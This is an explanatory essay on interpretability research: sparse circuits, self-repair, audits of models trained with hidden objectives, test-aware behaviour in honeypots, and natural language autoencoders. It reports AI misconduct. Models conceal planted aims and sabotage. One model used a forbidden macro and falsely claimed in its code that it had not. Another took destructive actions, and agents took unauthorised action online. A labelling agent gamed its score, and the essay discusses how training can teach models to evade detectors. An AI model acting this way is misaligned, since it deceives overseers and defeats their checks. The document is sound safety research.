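In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections directly by training small language models in which nearly all the parameters had to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest parameters in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so training can't easily spread a computation across thousands of connections.

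The researchers then tested the models on simple tasks involving Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while everything else stayed at its average activation. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The circuit works in three steps:

1. One neuron detects that a quotation mark of either type is present, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones.
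2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
3. The model uses the copied signal to choose the matching mark.

Besides the two neurons, the circuit uses one channel to find the mark, one to copy its type, and five channels of the running total. A person can follow every connection. The researchers confirmed that the circuit works with the rest of the model removed and that the model fails without the circuit.

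*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, describes the best-known circuit in an ordinary language model. GPT-2 small uses it to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and reproduces 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

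The 26 parts in Wang and colleagues' circuit can't be compared directly with the handful in OpenAI's, because an attention head is a much larger part than a neuron. Each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 parameters, so the circuit contains about 5 million, and Wang and colleagues also left all the model's neurons in place. The comparison somewhat favors the sparse model, since its task, matching quotation marks, is easier. Gao and colleagues ran a fairer test on sparse and ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text. On the same tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

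No company could train a leading model with this method. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because computer chips are built to process full tables of numbers and run little faster when some of those numbers are scattered zeros. In 2020 Rohin Shah worried that AI whose mechanisms people understood might cost 100 times as much as other AI, which is at the low end of the range for this method. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and legibility, but the researchers had not managed to keep them legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

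Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, with links that translate between the two models' activations, so that a change to a readable part of the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the original. The results were preliminary. This approach would make the method practical for models people use, but it would have the same problem as sparse autoencoders, because the readable model would be a substitute for the original and someone would have to measure its errors.

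Weight-sparse training lies between retrofitted transparency and transparency by design. Developers decide in advance what form an explanation can take by limiting each component to a few connections, but training determines what the components do, and people have to work that out afterwards. Researchers still had to discover the quotation-mark circuit, for example, even though the training method required it to be simple. Without needing a theory of how a mind should work, developers get some of the freedom that HRAD's researchers wanted to choose a system people can understand.

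Design choices that developers would adopt anyway may also make networks easier to understand. The changes that made Cammarata's InceptionV1 legible were meant to improve learning. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer types of neuron and the division of models into experts also favour sparse activations. None of these changes was made for interpretability, however, and developers could just as easily adopt a design that makes networks harder to understand.

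### When removing a part changes nothing

Researchers usually find out what a part of a network does by ablating it. Wang and colleagues found a problem with this method in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name into the answer, the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had done little of this work before took over. Researchers call this self-repair, and Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found it in a much larger language model in 2023.

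Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Before a transformer produces its answer, it divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Suppose the activations amount to 3 in the direction of the right answer and 4 in an unrelated direction. Their size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the right answer's score is 3/5, or 0.6. Now a researcher removes a head that contributed 2 of the 3. The score would fall to 0.2 if the divisor stayed at 5, but the divisor is now √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, so the score is about 0.24. The division has repaired a tenth of the damage, though no part of the network has changed what it does. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Nanda found that this effect could repair up to about 30% of the direct damage from removing a head, and that the amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts.

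Self-repair can make an important part look unimportant. It can also make two incompatible explanations look equally good. Imagine that head A adds 4 points to the right answer, and that head B adds 4 points only when A is silent. With both removed, the score is 0. The measure of faithfulness that Arora and colleagues use then gives:

- A circuit containing only A: (4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1
- A circuit containing only B: (4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1

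Both explanations get a perfect score, though they have no part in common and only A produces the output in normal use. The completeness test reveals the mistake, because removing A leaves a score of 4, whereas removing a complete circuit would leave 0. But someone still has to find B, and removing B alone changes nothing. If 20 parts can stand in for one another, there are about a million combinations to test by removal. If a developer disabled the part of a model responsible for some bad behaviour, another part could restore that behaviour.

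A network can also have several explanations even when it has no backup parts. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for the researchers to search for every possible explanation. They found many different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and many of the circuits had several valid interpretations. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when several of its possible values would produce the same data. Méloux and colleagues argue that this problem helps explain why interpretability produces so many false discoveries and findings that do not generalise.

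Several explanations of a network can all be right if they agree about what it will do, just as a car engine can be described in terms of forces or of heat. The danger is in explanations that agree on every input the researchers tried but differ on others. To choose between them, researchers have to run the network on an input for which the explanations make different predictions. They can check all four cases for a network with two logical inputs, but for a language model they may not know that a rival explanation exists. A high faithfulness score on familiar text therefore does not show what the model would do on the text that matters most.

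## Whether knowing the mechanism reveals aims and predicts new behaviour

The main promise of the HRAD agenda was that developers would know what their system was optimizing. They can't learn this from a list of labelled neurons. To test whether interpretability can reveal it, researchers have trained an aim into a model and asked people who don't know the aim to find it, as in Chris Olah's auditing game.

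### Looking for a planted aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

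Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. They report in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A sparse autoencoder helped the agents only if its training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching them. An auditor who had the documents could have searched them directly.

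Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models. They trained one of 14 behaviours into each model, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator made 16 attempts at each model, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool:

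| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the model has to finish | No | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Other tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. After the stronger training, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

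The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the best outside tools. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features about programming contests. The investigator saw them but asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

In these audits, then, investigators could have learned most of what they found without looking inside the models. The planted aims may also have been unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, while an aim that developed on its own might be more spread out. Whether a model hides its aim also matters. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI agent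 identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones, but those three had not been trained to hide the sabotage.

### A model that suspects a test

Anthropic faced a harder case before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, because no one had planted an aim in the model or knew the right answer. Its tests included 100 "honeypots", invented situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting files that incriminate it. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

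Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers investigated whether this suspicion explained the good behaviour. They compared the finished model with an earlier stage of its training and found that features for fake or suspicious content had become more active on such tests. They also calculated directions that might represent the suspicion, for example:

test direction = (activations after "the AI is undergoing testing") − (activations after "the AI is having a conversation")

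The researchers then pushed the model's activations the opposite way while it worked through the same honeypots. They tried 14 directions, including ten autoencoder features. The most effective made the model misbehave in 8% to 9% of cases, and most of the others did so in 5% or fewer, sometimes none. Pushing equally hard along ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the activations probably does not explain the result by itself.

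*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team, describes this as a rise from 0% to roughly 8% and says the model had been "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". Anthropic's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Its researchers found no sign that the model wanted to fool its testers, though they could not rule it out, and they suggest that suspecting a test may simply remind the model of its principles. When the model misbehaved with the suspicion suppressed, it most often went along with harmful instructions or leading situations rather than pursuing aims of its own.

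The 8% figure is also the highest result from many directions on one set of tests. On tests about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and on tests about financial crimes it stayed at zero. Even 8% was below the 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached on the honeypots without any interference. It is also unknown whether the altered model behaves like an unaltered one that believes a situation is real, since the change may also have damaged its reasoning.

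The model wrote about its suspicion that it was being tested, so testers could discover it without interpretability. Apollo Research, an outside tester, said it could not rule out that this suspicion partly explained the model's low rates of deception, Fortune (2025) reported. Testers could have tried to reduce the suspicion by making the situations more realistic, but only changing activations let them weaken the suspicion alone while keeping a situation the same. In one honeypot, the model had not mentioned a test, yet weakening the test direction made it delete the incriminating files. This suggests that unspoken suspicion had affected its choice.

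The method needed very little understanding of the network. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited the case as an example of simple methods working better than complex ones. The researchers found a belief that influences the model's behaviour, but not how the model weighs that belief against everything else when it decides what to do.

### Translating activations into words

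In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to ask what a model is representing without choosing a concept beforehand. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it.
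2. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads the description and calculates an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor for making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. It has two stages, because a plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation instead of a word. In the first stage, both learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 has written of the text behind each activation. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions without summaries to copy, training reinforces the ones that lead to good reconstructions, and the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

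The researchers measure success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

The score typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4 in the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 in the second. At 0.7, the reconstructions still miss 30% of the variation. The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

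They then returned to the model with the invented Oxford study. AI agents with an NLA could identify the root of its behaviour without any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read NLA descriptions in which the chocolate was an example of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the model's preferences.

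This is better evidence that aims can be read than the earlier audits provide, but it has limits. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented study. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. Agents that could search the part of the training data containing the study found it almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further advantage. NLAs are therefore most useful when auditors lack the training data or when no document describes the aim.

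NLAs have also helped explain behaviour that no one planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They could have found these examples by searching the data, but only if they had known what to look for.

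In another case, the instructions for a training task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and treated the line as a trick. The model's written output did not mention a grader.

It is hard to know when to believe such a description. NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is reading, and further training did not make these noticeably rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims are more often right when they concern broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recur across neighbouring words. But researchers found these patterns in claims about the text, which they can check. They have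 no independent record of what Mythos Preview was thinking, so they cannot check in the same way whether the patterns hold for claims about its thinking.

An NLA can also miss things. On a blackmail test, it detected less awareness of being tested than the model's responses openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 places in responses thousands of word fragments long. On ten of 16 sets of tests, however, it detected such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% for ordinary programming work. In seven of those ten sets, the model's responses never mentioned it.

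*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the verbalizer is only guessing from the surrounding text, in which case reading the transcript would do just as well. It uses models that have learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of a model, each with a different secret, read identical text, and the NLA gave a different answer for each, so it must have been using something in the activations. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a verbalizer built from the monitored model shares that model's prior assumptions, and the paper's own experiments do not separate the effect of those assumptions from what the verbalizer reads in the activation.

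Even an accurate description of an activation covers only what it contains, not how the network produced it or will use it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method does not reveal the algorithms a model uses. An auditor can learn from an NLA that a model is thinking about a grader without learning whether the model aims to please graders.

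### Deception without a deceptive part

Better tools for detecting bad thoughts might still leave out the most important cause of bad behaviour. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares argues that deception does not have to come from any deceptive component:

1. If an AI's aims differ from its operators', deceiving them may really help it achieve those aims. This is a fact about the world, whatever the AI is thinking.
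2. A capable AI is good at discovering useful facts and exploiting them.
3. It does this by combining general skills, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each skill is harmless, and the AI needs them for its ordinary work.
4. Training against deceptive thoughts suppresses the forms that developers recognise, but it leaves the general skills intact.
5. So as the AI improves, it may combine those skills in a new way that amounts to deception and that no detector recognises.

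Soares illustrates this with a fictional AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. The operators review unusually long instructions, which causes delays. Training has taught the AI to stop any thought about avoiding the review, so it sees only an unexplained delay and keeps failing to think about the cause. Another of its processes detects this failure and applies a standard remedy by translating the problem into an abstract network of points and connections and searching for a solution there. The solution is to send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way to get past its operators, but the detector did not react because it had never had to recognise deception in that form.

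Soares calls the story implausible in its details, and it is not evidence that current models work this way. But it does show a weakness in checking parts separately, because even complete and correct labels for each skill in the story would contain nothing alarming. Extending the detector to cover abstract networks might damage the AI's ability to plan routes or play strategy games, since those tasks use the same kind of reasoning.

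Deception without intent can also arise in much simpler systems. *Thoughts on Solving Deep Deception* discusses simulated organisms that misled the person overseeing them, although they had no thoughts about deceiving anyone. The overseer stopped this by noticing the particular unwanted result as it began and shutting it down, which requires knowing which result to watch for.

The argument is weaker against an explanation of the whole computation. In Soares's story, some points in the abstract network represent the operators, and the connections record how carefully each operator checks. Someone who could trace that information through the translation would see that the AI chose the weekday because of who was reviewing. They would have to follow how the AI used the information, since no part is labelled "deception".

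Soares allows two solutions. Developers could build an AI with aims that deception would never serve, so that it could consider deceiving people and correctly decide not to. Or they could ensure that it never combines its skills in ways that produce deception, which he thinks requires a deep understanding of those skills and how the AI recombines them. The first would remove the motive to deceive, as HRAD's researchers hoped to do. Interpretability could help with the second, but only if it explains combinations that did not occur in training.

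### Predicting behaviour without running the system

Even people who perfectly understood a complex agent's mechanism might be unable to predict its exact actions without running it, because of computational irreducibility. But people often predict roughly what a system will do without predicting each step. For example, a beginner who cannot predict a strong chess program's moves can still be confident of losing to it.

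Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 background instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers carried a penalty, and converted the edit into a change in activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

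Individual answers in this experiment were hard to predict because small changes to the prompt, or tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model, could alter them. The researchers could not reproduce the effect on the public version. A rough description still correctly predicted that raising the promised reward would make even answers more likely.

If exact prediction is impossible, knowing an agent's aims becomes more valuable. The beginner's forecast works because the chess program aims to win and is good at it. HRAD's researchers wanted similar grounds for trusting a smarter successor. The irreducibility argument therefore rules out a complete forecast, but not the knowledge they were seeking.

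A rough description can omit whatever matters most. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not misbehave in honeypots" was an accurate summary of 100 results, but it stopped being accurate when researchers weakened the model's suspicion. Knowing the mechanism can show which conditions a summary depends on. But people would have to find all the conditions that could overturn the summary before they could rely on it in new situations.

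### When the explained system changes

An explanation of fixed parameters can go out of date if developers train the network further or if the system learns during use, so an aim found earlier may no longer be there.

Some evidence suggests that tools for reading a model's activations still work after small changes to the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also works on lightly retrained versions of its original model, with noticeably worse reconstructions only for the largest model tested. Using the NLA to compare activations before and after retraining recovered most of the secret words. This method was worse than the best existing methods at detecting a broader change for the worse in a model's behaviour, but better than one that used only outputs.

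Developers might therefore not need a new tool after every update, but they would still have to run the existing one again on the updated system. The retraining in these experiments was light and narrow. Longer learning could change what the activations mean, and the tool's errors would then be hardest to notice when the system had changed most.

Tools create a different problem because they can change what a system does while its parameters stay the same. A model that keeps notes acts partly on text that does not exist when someone examines its parameters. Its actions may also have effects it does not expect. Anthropic found four incidents of this kind in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given Claude access to the open internet. Even a perfect reading of Claude's parameters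 could not have revealed this mistake.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test in July 2026. The institute had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. To predict such behaviour, people would need to know a model's aims and how those aims interact with what it is able to do.

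Other agents complicate prediction further. Suppose one shop's program always sets its price 2% below a rival's, and the rival's program sets its price 10% above the first shop's. After each round, the price is

0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078

times what it was before, so it more than doubles in ten rounds. Neither program aims at high prices, and a complete explanation of either one alone would not reveal the rise. Someone who understood both could predict it with a single multiplication. The lesson is that people have to explain the combined system, which is much harder when the agents are language models that can write anything to one another.

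Designing an AI to be transparent would not remove all these difficulties. A designer can try to ensure that an AI keeps its goals when it modifies itself, but must also anticipate faulty connections and other agents. The fixed-parameters argument is therefore strongest against interpretability when a system keeps learning, because the argument applies equally to designed and trained systems when the problem comes from outside the system.

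### Recovered aims and specified goals

Someone who specifies a goal by design can say exactly how it leads to choices. Daniel Dewey's theoretical agent, for example, gives each plan the value

value of plan = Σ over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the plan) × (value of the outcome)

and picks the plan with the highest total. Anyone who knows these quantities can work out what the agent would choose in a situation it has never met. That is how Dewey could show that it has no incentive to seize its own reward button. The goal might still be a bad one, and no one has built a highly capable AI of this kind.

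Researchers have found some influences on trained models' choices, but not a rule for how those influences combine. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it recognises these actions as transgressive while it takes them. A specified goal would determine how much that recognition counts against the benefit of finishing the task, but the evidence from the internals shows only that the recognition is there. A trained model might not even have one stable set of values for such a rule to describe.

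Correctly identifying a model's aim can still leave much of its behaviour unknown. In the audit of the model with the invented Oxford study, an NLA helped agents discover that the model was exploiting reward-model biases, but it did not help them find significantly more of the 47 preferences that the model acted on.

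## Whether understanding can keep pace with the systems

The developers of an AI that was transparent by design would understand it before they first ran it. Interpretability researchers can only start once training has produced a network to study, and they have to start again with the next model. If understanding a model takes longer than building its successor, they will fall further behind with each model, even if their methods work perfectly.

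Some of the work of explaining one model carries over to others. Developers often make several models by further training the same base model, and Shone and Dunlap found that this training reuses functions the neurons already had. Comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the base model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A team could therefore explain a base model once and then study only the differences in the models trained from it. But researchers have to describe the neurons of a new base model from scratch.

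### The size of the job

The one-layer model that Anthropic's researchers studied in 2023 had 512 neurons, as Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* points out. The open model Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million. Suppose that a person needs half an hour to study a neuron and write a description of it, and works 2,000 hours a year. For automated work, a price is available from Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, who built an agent that describes the features of a sparse autoencoder for $0.39 to $1.70 each. If a neuron costs the same and takes an agent ten minutes, the totals for Qwen3-32B are:

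| | By hand | By automated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed time per neuron | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time | 820,000 hours (410 working years) | 270,000 hours |
| Time with many workers | 2.7 years for 150 people | 11 days for 1,000 agents |
| Cost | $82 million at $100 an hour | $0.6 million to $2.8 million |

In 2025, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full-time. The largest models now have more than a trillion parameters. If the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of parameters, such a model has about 50 million neurons. Describing them all would take people 12,500 working years, or more than 80 years for 150 people. AI agents could do it for $20 million to $85 million, which a leading AI company could afford.

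This cost covers only labels. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100 connections per neuron to explain most of one simple task. At that rate, Qwen3-32B would have 164 million connections to explain, which would cost $64 million to $280 million at the same price each. The true number of connections could be much higher, because different tasks use different connections and the estimate leaves out attention heads. Still, money and agents' time are probably smaller obstacles than getting the descriptions right and combining them into an account of what the model will do.

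### What AI agents do now

Every researcher and engineer at Goodfire uses AI tools daily, according to the company's *You and your research agent*. Goodfire also sells its research platform, Silico, for $1,000 a month, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire work out what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouping similar cases into "modes". Their agents' written descriptions reached 95% accuracy against random text and are most precise for roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations.

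Parkhamchuk and Payne looked more closely at how automated descriptions go wrong. They started with Delphi, a widely used tool that shows a language model some text that activates a feature and asks what the examples have in common. When they checked 50 of its descriptions by hand, 19 (38%) failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature's real job seemed to be predicting the next word.
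- Three were unclear or too long.
- Two were false. One described a feature for word fragments ending in "u" as a feature for "short substrings".

They then gave an agent tools to test its ideas, for instance by writing sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. For 27 features, they measured how well a language model could use each description to pick out the sentences that activated the feature. Delphi's descriptions scored 85%, the agent's 81%, and the human experts' 58%.

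The experts' low score reflects the test more than their ability. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". An expert's description that covered all three scored 59%, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Simple descriptions were easier for the scoring model to apply, even when they were incomplete. The agent received its score as it worked, and it once reworded a description 45 times to gain 2 percentage points without investigating any further. It also rarely tested how a feature affected the model's output, because the scores did not reward this.

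This study was small and used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best model now available. Better models should make fewer factual mistakes, but they may also be better at raising a flawed score. Other scoring methods have flaws too. EleutherAI, which makes Delphi, describes a feature that responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts. A model told only to expect "stop" could predict activity every time the word appeared and still score well.

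Automated tools also tend to overlook how a neuron affects the output. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of their neuron for "John" did not mention John, because it covered only the text that made the neuron fire. Cammarata's auditing tool had a similar problem with a neuron for the *Titanic*. It examined only earlier text and described the neuron as doing unrelated jobs, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". These mistakes are easy to fix once someone notices them, but if a tool repeats the same mistake across a million neurons, the errors do not cancel out.

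Agents can also carry out whole studies. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which evaluates AI-written interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. Average failure rates reached 27.3% on one group of consistency checks and 23.3% on whether the research gave enough justification. In one replication, the agent found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but the circuit scored 0.72 instead of 0.66 on a measure of how well it matched the model.

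Even a successful replication is weak evidence that an agent could explain an unfamiliar model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may remember the published analysis or rely on superficial clues, and that the published explanation may itself be incomplete. Testing the agent on a network that no one has explained would be fairer, but there would be no known explanation to compare with its answer.

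### Explanations that only AI systems read

By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each word fragment. At one second per neuron label, a person would need 79 hours to read the labels for a single fragment. In practice, people would therefore read a summary written by one AI and checked by another.

People can trust a computer-checked proof that no one has read, because they understand the program that checked it. A language model that judges explanations is another large network that no one fully understands, which is the kind of check Daniel Filan wanted to avoid. The model that writes an explanation and the model that judges it may also make the same mistakes, and Parkhamchuk and Payne used one model for both tasks.

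If a person checks 300 randomly chosen descriptions and finds them all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. For Qwen3-32B, that still allows about 16,000 wrong descriptions, which could easily include everything relevant to a rare and dangerous behaviour.

People may also check less carefully than they should. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which studies AI-written explanations of automated decisions on an energy grid, cites older research showing that operators accept wrong automated recommendations without looking for contrary evidence. The paper assumes, without testing it, that a well-written but false explanation would mislead operators in the same way.

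The best safeguard is an experiment whose result people can see for themselves. For example, a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words, suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. The couplet then ended differently about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". In the case where the model answered an English speaker in Russian, they replaced "vodka" in the user's message with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, so the mention of vodka was not the only cause.

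Such experiments let people confirm particular claims without trusting the AI that made them. But someone still has to choose claims that matter and make sure the experiment would have come out differently if the claim were false. A claim that a model contains nothing dangerous is the hardest to check this way, because no single experiment can test it.

### When training uses the measure

Once developers have a tool that detects a bad trait, they will be tempted to train the trait away. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive, and a detector flags 90 of those and none of the honest ones. If the developers discard every flagged model, 10 of the remaining 910 are deceptive, so a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being deceptive.

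Suppose they instead train the 90 flagged models until the detector no longer flags them. Sixty become honest, while 30 stay deceptive in a form the detector misses. All 1,000 models now pass, and 40 of them are deceptive. The training has made more than half of the deceptive models honest, but a model that passes now has a 4% chance of being deceptive, and the detector cannot find any of the deceptive models that remain.

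Yudkowsky objects to training a network against a detector because the detector looks at only part of what the network computes. Training can change that part enough to pass the detector while leaving the behaviour in place. How often this happens depends on whether that change is easier for training to find than one that removes the behaviour.

Training on a model's answers can have a similar effect. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget knowledge that would help someone carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and examining neurons helped show how. Interpretability could expose the problem here because the training had not targeted the neurons.

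Developers could therefore keep their best interpretability tools out of training and use them only for a final test. This protects the tools only partly, because a company that keeps adjusting its methods until a model passes is still selecting for models that pass the test, though far more slowly than gradient descent would.

### Intentional design

Some researchers think developers can use interpretability during training without ruining it. Developers now train a model, test it, change the data or the rewards and train it again. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes controlling what a model learns from each example. Goodfire illustrates this with a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would improve the model's maths and also make it talk like a pirate. With intentional design, the developers would:

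1. Work out the gradient for the example, which shows how training would change the model.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to divide that change among features with readable labels.
3. Decide which changes to keep, such as those for maths, and which to reject, such as those for pirate speech.
4. Update the model with an algorithm that respects the choice.

In Goodfire's simple demonstration, the score for each feature in the second step is

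average over word fragments of f × (d · g)

where f is the feature's activation, d is its direction and g is the gradient with respect to the model's activations at that point. The product d · g is large when the training would push the activations strongly along the feature's direction.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because deleting the pirate direction from the gradient only works for a while before the model learns the same thing from the data in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this by not working against gradient descent, though so far they mostly handle fairly simple behaviours. In the long run, an AI with a written set of principles might choose what to learn from each example.

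Goodfire wants an approach between two extremes, accepting any method that gives the right outputs and having to know how to write the program by hand. Like weight-sparse training, this would give developers back some of the control a designer has.

Goodfire has some evidence against the objection that a model will learn to fool the detector. It trained a model to hallucinate less, using rewards from a probe. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not earn rewards by rearranging its own activations. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

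This result is encouraging, but deception would be a harder case. The frozen copy can react only to the text it is given, so it would not penalise a thought that never affected what the model wrote. A model that hallucinates is also not trying to avoid detection.

Another objection is that developers who use interpretability in training lose it as an independent test. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. It admits that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, in which case training that makes one tool unreliable could make the others unreliable too. It also says the possible solutions are still hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

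The proposal also depends on the labels. If 38% of them were faulty, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, developers would often keep or reject the wrong lesson. Even correct labels could go out of date, because training can change what a component does. A method that helps models learn more from each example could also make AI more capable as well as safer, which is the danger Soares saw in successful interpretability. Goodfire says it does not want to build superintelligence through self-improving AI, but other companies could use the same methods to do so.

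### More labour or less time

Goodfire and MIRI both expect AI to advance quickly but draw opposite conclusions. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire argues that language models can do the tedious work of sorting through a network's parts, which would let interpretability tools improve along with the models they study. Goodfire also expects developers will soon be able to predict how much understanding a given amount of computation will yield. MIRI thinks technical research is very unlikely to succeed before someone builds superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt.

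Using AI to speed up interpretability research does not help it catch up if AI development speeds up equally. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers are 30 years from being able to interpret advanced AI reliably and six years from building dangerous AI. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, reliable interpretation is three years away and dangerous AI is about seven months away. For interpretability to be ready in time, AI would have to speed it up at least five times as much as it speeds up AI development.

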